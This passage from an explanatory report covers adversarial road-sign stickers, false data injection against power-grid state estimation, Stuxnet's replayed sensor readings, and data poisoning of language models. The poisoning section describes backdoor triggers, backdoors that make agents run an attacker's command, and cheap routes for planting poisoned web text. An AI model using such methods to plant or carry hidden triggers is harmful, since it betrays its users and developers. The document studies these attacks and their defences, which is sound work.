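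The protection is partial. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several defences on a widely used type of network. With one of them, the network classified 86 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only about half under strong attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures were 61 per cent and roughly a quarter. Larger networks do better, but they also lose accuracy on unaltered pictures. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks are between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than a typical model with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would predict such a loss.

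Older claims of robustness need particular caution. *Auto-ART* reports that re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks, showed that most of the original papers had overstated accuracy under attack by more than ten points. A model that resists attack also does not necessarily see as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

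The standard training also suits road signs poorly, because it prepares a model for slight changes to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes large changes to a few. Makers can train on stickers instead, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *AdROD* that a model may then learn to resist only the kinds of sticker it has seen. Their system generates a fresh group of slightly different detectors for every frame, so an attacker cannot prepare a sticker for the exact models in use. Running ten detectors continuously slowed a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4, so a version that needs less computing runs the group only when an object suddenly disappears from view.

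Programs that find and remove suspicious patches also involve a trade-off. Ma and colleagues tried three against their false signs. The most effective one let 44 per cent of the attacks through, and the detector found only 4 per cent of genuine signs when it was in use. Another preserved 97 per cent of genuine detections but let 83 per cent of the attacks through.

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. PatchCleanser, one such defence, covers different parts of a picture with masks, two at a time. The masks are large and numerous enough that at least one will hide any sticker up to a given size. If the model gives the right answer for every pair of masks, no sticker up to that size can change the final result. The method works poorly for road signs because a mask big enough to hide a sticker can also hide the digits of a speed limit.

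With ordinary training, the PatchCleanser defence could guarantee its answer for only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of German test signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised this to between 53.5 and 60 per cent by training the models on masked pictures. The guarantee covers only a single reading of a sign, not the car's response.

An attack using an altered road sign enters at the perception level, because the attacker changes only what the camera sees. The flaw it exploits is at the software level, in the patterns the model learned, although no line of code is wrong. The effect is a misreading of the road, which is also at the perception level and is dangerous only if the rest of the car acts on it.

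## False measurements in a power grid and at Natanz

The control centre of a power grid compares readings from many meters, so one false reading usually stands out. In a false data injection attack, the attacker alters several readings together so that they still agree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to do this without triggering the standard alarm. They tested the attack only in simulations. Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used a cruder form of the idea against real machinery, replaying old readings to hide what it was doing.

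### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

In a power grid, generators, customers and lines meet at points called buses. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues used, the state of the grid is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus. Each angle describes how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. The angles at the two ends of a line determine how much power flows along it. Meters measure these flows and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, and send their readings to the control centre.

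The model relates the readings to the state by the equation

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* lists the *m* readings, *x* the *n* state variables and *e* the meter errors. *H* is a table with a row for each meter and a column for each state variable. Engineers calculate it from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has more meters than state variables, so the readings contain redundant information.

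Because of the errors, no state fits every reading exactly. The computer therefore looks for the estimate *x̂* that fits best, giving more weight to more accurate meters. If *W* is the table of weights, the solution is

*x̂* = (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWz*.

One broken meter can badly distort this estimate. To check for this, the computer calculates what each meter should have read if the estimate were correct and subtracts that from the actual reading. These differences form the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. If its size, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), exceeds a threshold *τ*, the computer raises a bad-data alarm. Operators choose *τ* so that ordinary meter errors rarely cause an alarm. After an alarm, the computer can remove the reading with the largest residual, relative to that meter's normal error, and estimate the state again. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids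 with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) describes this as one of several ways to find the faulty meter.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and both read 5. The best estimate is their average, 5, and the residual is zero. If an attacker raises one reading by 2, the average becomes 6. One meter is now 1 above the estimate and the other is 1 below it, so the size of the residual is √2, or about 1.4, which triggers an alarm set at a threshold of 1. If the attacker instead raises both readings by 2, the estimate becomes 7 and the residual stays at zero.

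### Why the residual stays the same

The same trick works on a whole grid. Let *a* be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. The formula for the estimate then gives

*x̂*_new = *x̂* + (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWa*.

Suppose the attacker picks any list of errors *c*, one for each state variable, and sets *a* = *Hc*. The added term becomes (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹(*HᵀWH*)*c*, which is just *c*. The estimate therefore shifts by exactly the amount the attacker chose, while the new residual is

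(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the old residual. In the example with two meters, *H* is a column of two ones and *c* is 2, so the attacker adds 2 to each reading.

The attack works because *Hc* is the change the meters would show if the state of the grid had really shifted by *c*. The residual measures only whether the readings agree with one another, so lowering the threshold doesn't help detect the attack. The attacker can make the errors in *c* as large as they like.

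An attacker who controls too few meters for an exact match can still exploit the tolerance for ordinary measurement errors. In the example, raising one reading by 1.4 leaves a residual just under the threshold of 1 and shifts the estimate by 0.7. The 2011 journal version by Liu, Ning and Reiter calls this a generalised attack. Unlike an exact match, it can shift the estimate only by a limited amount.

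### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate *Hc*, the attacker needs to know *H*, which changes whenever a line or other equipment goes out of service. Liu and colleagues note that this information is normally available only in well-guarded control centres. The attacker also has to change the readings, either by tampering with the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or by intercepting the data before the computer estimates the state.

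The number of meters depends on the attacker's aim. Changing one voltage angle affects only the readings at that bus, at its neighbours and on the lines between them. If a bus has a single line with a meter at each end, only four readings change: the two on the line and one at each bus it connects, which records the power entering or leaving there. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses and found that four meters were enough in every one. On the largest, an ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find a suitable set of four.

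| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters to alter, of 1,122 |
|---|---|
| Shift whichever estimate is easiest to shift | 4 |
| Shift any one chosen estimate, even if others also change | At most 27 |
| Shift any one chosen estimate and no others | Fewer than 40 |
| Shift ten chosen estimates and no others | 55 to 140 |

An attacker who cannot choose which meters to control needs many more of them. In tests with a random 30 per cent of the meters, the attacker could mount an undetectable attack about 60 per cent of the time in the 300-bus grid, but only 10 per cent of the time in the 118-bus grid. Success is certain only when the attacker controls more than *m* − *n* meters, because the remaining meters are then too few to determine the state. In the 300-bus grid, that means more than 822 of the 1,122 meters.

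These results are about errors in an estimate, not power cuts. A false estimate could lead an operator to raise a generator's output unnecessarily or overlook an overloaded line, but experienced staff might notice that something was wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks did not pose an immediate threat to power grids.

### Defences and criticism of the model

A defence also follows from the equation *a* = *Hc*. If an operator secures *n* meters whose readings determine all *n* state variables, an attacker cannot change those readings, so *c* must be zero. By this reasoning, 300 secure meters would protect the 300-bus grid against any exact attack, and the other 822 could remain exposed. Liu and colleagues credit Bobba and colleagues (2010) with working out the minimum number of meters to protect. They also describe a proposal by Oliver Kosut and colleagues to compare the estimate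 with what operators know about the grid's usual state. In the example with two meters, an estimate of 7 would look suspicious if the true value had never been above 6, even with a residual of zero.

Critics have concentrated on the linear equation, which is only an approximation. Engineers sometimes use it because the full equations take longer to solve and don't always produce an answer. Suppose the first meter reads *x* and the second reads *x*²/5, so both read 5 when *x* is 5. Near that point, the second reading rises about twice as fast as the first. An attacker trying to add 5 to the estimate using the linear approximation will therefore raise the readings by 5 and 10, to 10 and 15. But if *x* were 10, the second meter would read 20. The estimate that best fits both false readings leaves a residual of about 1.3, enough to trigger the alarm. Trying to add only 2 leaves a residual of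 about 0.3, which would pass as ordinary error.

*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) therefore judges attacks based on the linear model more likely to fail against the full equations. An attacker who knew the operator's current estimate could calculate the right readings exactly, but the review considers that estimate hard to obtain. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) adds that the forged readings must also balance at any bus with no generator or customers, because the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. The attacker may thus need to alter readings across a whole area of the grid.

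*Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) weakens this criticism by presenting an attack on the full equations that doesn't require knowing the electrical properties of any line. The attacker needs less knowledge but still has to alter the readings, so getting access to the meters and their communications is the more durable obstacle.

Recent defences look for traces that a forgery leaves in the data. Readings generated by a neural network can lack the random noise of real meters, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this to detect them. This method should work less well against an attacker who adds *Hc* to live readings, because those readings keep their noise. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) focuses on low-magnitude attacks, which are the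 hardest to distinguish from meter error.

### Stuxnet's attack on the valves

At Natanz, Iran enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. Siemens industrial controllers ran the process. These small computers read sensors and operated valves and motors, and the Stuxnet worm took them over. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it.

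Stuxnet contained two different attacks. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed an early version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version targeted the valves that let gas into and out of the centrifuges. The code waited about a month, until the cascades were running steadily. It then recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds and began to replay them in place of the live ones.

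While this recording played, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of up to six cascades. It left the valves open in the stage where gas enters, so gas flowed in but could not leave, and the pressure rose. The code waited until the pressure exceeded five times its expected value, high enough that the gas could turn solid, or until about two hours had passed. It then opened most of a second group of valves and blocked any attempt to change the equipment for another seven minutes.

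Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the controller's legitimate program kept running during the attack, but it was using recorded readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. The deception therefore affected the automatic controls and alarms as well as the operators' screens. Libicki gives a similar example of a power station with fooled sensors, but his attacker wanted to cause an unnecessary shutdown, while Stuxnet's makers wanted to stop the system from shutting down when it should.

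The analysts disagree about the second group of valves. Symantec, where McDonald and colleagues worked, thought they controlled the flow between stages. Langner believes most of them released excess pressure. These valves would have spoiled the attack by opening, and each had its own pressure controller, separate from the main Siemens controller. Langner infers that Stuxnet altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would register any pressure as normal. If so, the attackers had to feed false readings to two sets of controls that might otherwise have exposed the problem.

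### Stuxnet's attack on the motors

A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges, which normally spun at about 1,064 Hz, or turns per second. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the code set the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 Hz for 50 minutes and then returned it to 1,064 Hz, after which the cycle began again.

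The centrifuges may not have reached these speeds. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that a motor starting at 1,064 Hz would reach only about 1,381 Hz in 15 minutes. The rotor would almost certainly break between 1,400 and 1,432 Hz, but vibration could destroy it at a lower speed.

Accounts also differ on how Stuxnet hid the speed changes from the monitoring software. Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded normal frequencies and played them back to the software. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that only the valve attack replayed recorded sensor readings. He argues that the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, which then stopped updating the speeds in its memory, so the monitoring software would have kept reading the last normal values. The accounts may be partly compatible,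 since Symantec describes code on the monitoring computer and Langner describes code in the controller. In both accounts, the software would have shown normal speeds while the real ones changed.

Symantec also found that the code suspended part of the controller's program that may have handled emergency shutdowns. Operators who noticed a problem might therefore have been unable to stop the machines safely.

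### The software flaws that let Stuxnet in

The early version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. It exploited a flaw in how Step 7 loaded program libraries. Later versions also exploited several Windows flaws, including one in the printing system, and used a default password in Siemens' monitoring software. They carried stolen digital certificates, which made the malware look like legitimate driver software. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop.

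Once Stuxnet reached the controllers, it relied less on errors in the code. Langner points out that it used legitimate features, such as the ability to overwrite stored sensor readings. In Howard and Longstaff's terms, these are design vulnerabilities, which a manufacturer cannot remove as easily as a programming error. Siemens controllers remain a target. In August 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a warning from US agencies about attacks on them.

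### What is known about the damage

Stuxnet's code is good evidence of what its makers intended but not of what happened in the plant. Langner (2011) also drew this distinction.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet could replace or freeze live readings | Analysis of the code | Documented |
| Its target was Natanz | The code looks for 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and for labels that match the plant's | Strong inference |
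| Many centrifuges broke around the end of 2009 | Iran replaced about 1,000 | Replacement documented, breakage inferred |
| Stuxnet broke them | Timing, the speeds in the code and an Iranian statement | Inferred |
| False readings deceived the staff | The design of the code | Inferred |

International Atomic Energy Agency inspection reports show that 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant were disconnected by early 2010. Albright and colleagues cite a normal failure rate of up to 10 per cent a year. At that rate, roughly 220 of the 8,692 installed centrifuges would fail in three months, so the loss of about 1,000 in a similar period was unusual. In November 2010, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

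Other causes were possible, such as a batch of badly made parts. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls Stuxnet looked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months, although it remained well below what the centrifuges could in theory produce.

Some later accounts are more confident that Stuxnet was the cause. By October 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), which had published Albright and colleagues' report, wrote that Stuxnet "led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges". A chapter from the Project on Nuclear Issues (2017) treats Stuxnet as the established cause. Langner was more cautious in 2013, noting that nobody knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected and that the problems could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet probably did break centrifuges, because its code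 closely matched the plant, but the figure of 1,000 estimates how many Iran replaced rather than how many Stuxnet destroyed.

The evidence that it deceived operators is weaker still. Langner could not find the monitoring software targeted by the speed attack in any photograph or video of the control rooms, though it may have been running elsewhere. The plant's routine centrifuge failures may have hidden the attack as effectively as the false readings did. Centrifuges broke so often that Iran had designed the system to isolate failed ones and keep going, and staff were used to seeing failures on their screens. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says it is unclear why the attack targeted the valves of only six of 18 cascades, but points out that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the plant's operator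 suspicious.

### What extra sensors can and cannot do

Extra sensors are a good defence against accidents because separate faults rarely coincide. If each of two meters fails on one day in 100, independently of the other, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, and even then they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. But an attacker who can reach both meters through the same substation computer needs only one break-in to change both readings and make them agree.

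A third meter can make the result worse. Suppose the true value is 5 and the attacker controls two of three meters, which now read 7, 7 and 5. The average is 6.33, and the alarm sounds because the readings disagree. But the correct reading is farthest from the average, so a computer that removes the reading with the largest residual will discard it. The new estimate is 7, with no residual. Engineers already knew that related errors could make a good meter look faulty, and had developed more elaborate tests for such errors. Liu and colleagues showed that those tests also fail against *a* = *Hc*, because they start from the same residual.

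Libicki's proposal to use different types of sensors in different places helps only if their readings also travel by separate routes. At Natanz, the readings that reached the legitimate program, the alarms and the screens passed through the controller that Stuxnet had infected. Langner observes that industrial safety systems often have spare components, but that designers include these to cope with faults, not cyber attacks.

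Some protections at Natanz remained outside the attackers' control. The speed attack did not disable the separate system that isolated failing centrifuges, which may have limited the damage. Staff in the centrifuge hall could also have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. In the valve attack, the recording could repeat the same 21 seconds about 350 times in two hours. Real sensors would hardly ever repeat values so exactly, and a separate program could have checked for this. A single independent source can reveal false readings, but only if someone checks it and takes it seriously when every screen shows normal values.

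False data injection enters at the hardware level if the attacker tampers with a meter, or at the software level if they change the readings on their way to the control centre. The flaw is in the design of the check, which tests only whether the readings agree with each other. The effect is at the perception level and becomes physical only if an operator or automatic control acts on the false estimate.

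Stuxnet entered at the software level, through infected files, and exploited flaws in Windows and Siemens software as well as the design of the controllers. It was meant to act at two levels, by damaging the centrifuges and by feeding false measurements to the automatic controls and staff who might have stopped it.

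## A few hundred poisoned documents in a language model's training data

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. This happens before the model is in use, whereas Stuxnet fed false readings to controllers that were already running. Language models are exposed because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

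Besides planting such hidden behaviour, attackers may poison data to make a model worse at everything or to spread a false belief to anyone who asks about a subject. These aims require different amounts of poisoned text, so the figure of 250 does not apply to all of them.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so an attacker who wants a phrase to trigger some behaviour writes documents in which the behaviour follows the phrase.

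In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens that looked like gibberish in many languages. Training on each document pushes the model's weights towards predicting random tokens after the trigger. The opening text differs each time, so the trigger is the only thing that reliably comes before the gibberish. Clean documents do little to weaken this link because they almost never contain the trigger.

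The researchers measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens the probability *pᵢ*, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *pₙ*)/*n*).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

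### Seventy-two models

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

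The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the largest model's by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes largely overlapped.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

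420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016,

or 0.00016 per cent. That is about one token in 620,000.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents (%) | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 155,000 |

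Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

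### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed percentage

Earlier studies assumed an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, used 0.1 per cent. If attackers needed that share, they would have to place 155,000 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, 22 times as many as for the smallest one. Larger models would be safer because they train on more text. If 250 documents are always enough, larger models don't have that protection. A developer who collects more text also has to draw on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to publish.

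Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked after a similar number of poisoned documents when they varied only the amount of clean text.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each paired with a trigger, an instruction to care only about passing the test. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, roughly the same rate as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean and lacked the instruction, the rate rose to 16 per cent. The researchers think that a model trained only on poisoned examples has no basis for linking the behaviour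 to the trigger rather than the task, and that clean examples of the same task provide one. An auditor who tested the poisoned batch alone might therefore approve it.

*SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in how agents use tools, fits this explanation. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, but when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

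### More harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish is a mild harm and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from bulk text. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

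Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

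The backdoor survived with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file location in the user's request, it worked on 13 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts. A rare string of characters planted in other text worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

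These results do not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to cause harmful behaviour. The 0.1 per cent used by Hu and colleagues is about 500,000 documents at their document length, or 2,000 times as many. When they cut the number to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. More harmful behaviour may need far more poisoned documents, although the later training could also explain some of the difference.

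Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size. But the three models they tested were all smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier study. The three were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant as the training data grows.

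An attacker who can tamper with the later stages of training doesn't need poison planted earlier to survive them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned fine-tuning datasets and ready-made models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

A developer can test a model on thousands of questions and still miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct unknown triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all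 13 about 5 per cent of the time. Microsoft's scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms.

Other methods get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars. The method produced a group of related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. An investigator could still use them to decide where to look.

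Switching off a backdoor is harder if nobody knows what activates it. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt to switch off backdoors in 16 models by altering the models' internal signals as they ran. Changes based on a general test for hidden behaviour worked no better than random ones. Changes based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

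Developers can also search the training data, and they have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. But a search for gibberish or suspicious commands will not catch everything. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can teach a language model a behaviour that never appears in the data.

### Getting documents into a training set

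Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting any poisoned documents into a training set limits attackers more than the number they need. Two studies have estimated this difficulty.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined image datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have expired, so an attacker can buy them and supply different pictures. The researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. In a private test, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

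Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which many developers use as a complete copy released twice a month. The copying program saves articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is saved. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but it remains in the copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent attacks on that scale.

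The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two datasets they checked. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets published checksums, which let users reject any picture that has changed, even if the change is harmless. In one older dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, because many site owners had resized or re-saved them. Checksums also cannot help if a page was already malicious when the maintainers first recorded it.

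Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered a cheaper route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers replaced these with their own text, 71.9 per cent of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters of a real training set. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

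0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers used stored pages to avoid harming real websites, and some of those sites would have blocked automated posts.

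The comments were also readable questions and answers rather than gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. The documents that worked well for Souly and colleagues might therefore never reach a model trained on rewritten text.

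### Lower quality and false beliefs

Some people want to make models worse in general. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make chatbots useless. A few hundred pages are unlikely to achieve this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the training text with random material and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It followed

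Δ ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*, whatever the number of documents. For this aim, a larger training set does protect the model.

To study false beliefs, Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often models with up to 1.3 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. It fell to 54 per cent after clean instruction training, compared with 51.3 per cent for a model trained without the claims. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, whereas the backdoors in Hu and colleagues'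 agents grew stronger with model size. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to weaken the backdoor.

| Aim | Who is affected | What the effect depends on | Would an ordinary test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | Every user | Poisoned share of the data | Yes |
| Plant a backdoor | Users whose input contains the trigger | Mainly the number of poisoned documents | Only if it contains the trigger |
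| Spread a false belief | Anyone who asks about the subject | Poisoned share, levelling off in the larger models | Only if it covers the subject |

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the non-profit American Sunlight Project thought the network was meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. This tactic is known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions.

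Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had included in its count answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

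Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable sources had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the citations to these "data voids" rather than to successful manipulation. Their counts are good evidence that the problem was small but weaker evidence about its cause, because a campaign that deliberately filled such gaps would produce the same pattern. Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors come from data voids and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting the voids.

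The chatbots in this test could also search the web, so a link to a Pravda site may have come from a search rather than from what the model learned in training. An operator can block a website from search results much more easily than remove its influence from the model's weights.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked at the training data directly. Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, out of roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. To find out whether propaganda had reached a model, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles. It completed almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It did not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although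 Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Most Pravda articles appeared after this model's training data ended in December 2023, so the researchers could not test for them. Their prediction that the network would "almost certainly skew" future models' answers goes beyond their evidence. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence has memorised the text, but it may still reject the claim when a user asks about it. DFRLab also maintains that only complete retraining can remove harmful content from a model's weights, but Graf and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary later training can remove much of a planted bias, at least in small models.

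### Misinforming a learner or tampering with a product

Poisoning can look like a perception-level attack on the model. The training program runs as its makers intended, and the attacker only supplies misleading material, like the invented case histories in Libicki's health server. Graf and colleagues similarly describe web crawlers and language models as the "readers" of propaganda. The attacker often needs no unauthorised access, since people may publish what they like on their own websites.

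Poisoning also resembles product tampering, such as contaminating an ingredient before it reaches the factory. The developer sells or publishes the model, and users receive it with a hidden defect. In this view, it matters little that the contamination arrived as text, because the poisoned documents changed the weights and so made the program do something its owner never authorised.

The attacker's aim helps to decide between these views. Someone who plants claims about Boeing or Ukraine wants the model to give a false account of the world, which is what a perception-level attack does. The gibberish documents make no claim about the world. They contain a pattern, in which nonsense follows a certain word, and the model learns that pattern correctly. The result works like a hidden instruction in a program, much closer to a software-level attack, even though it is stored in numbers. (False notes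 in an agent's stored memory can also change its behaviour, without any training.)

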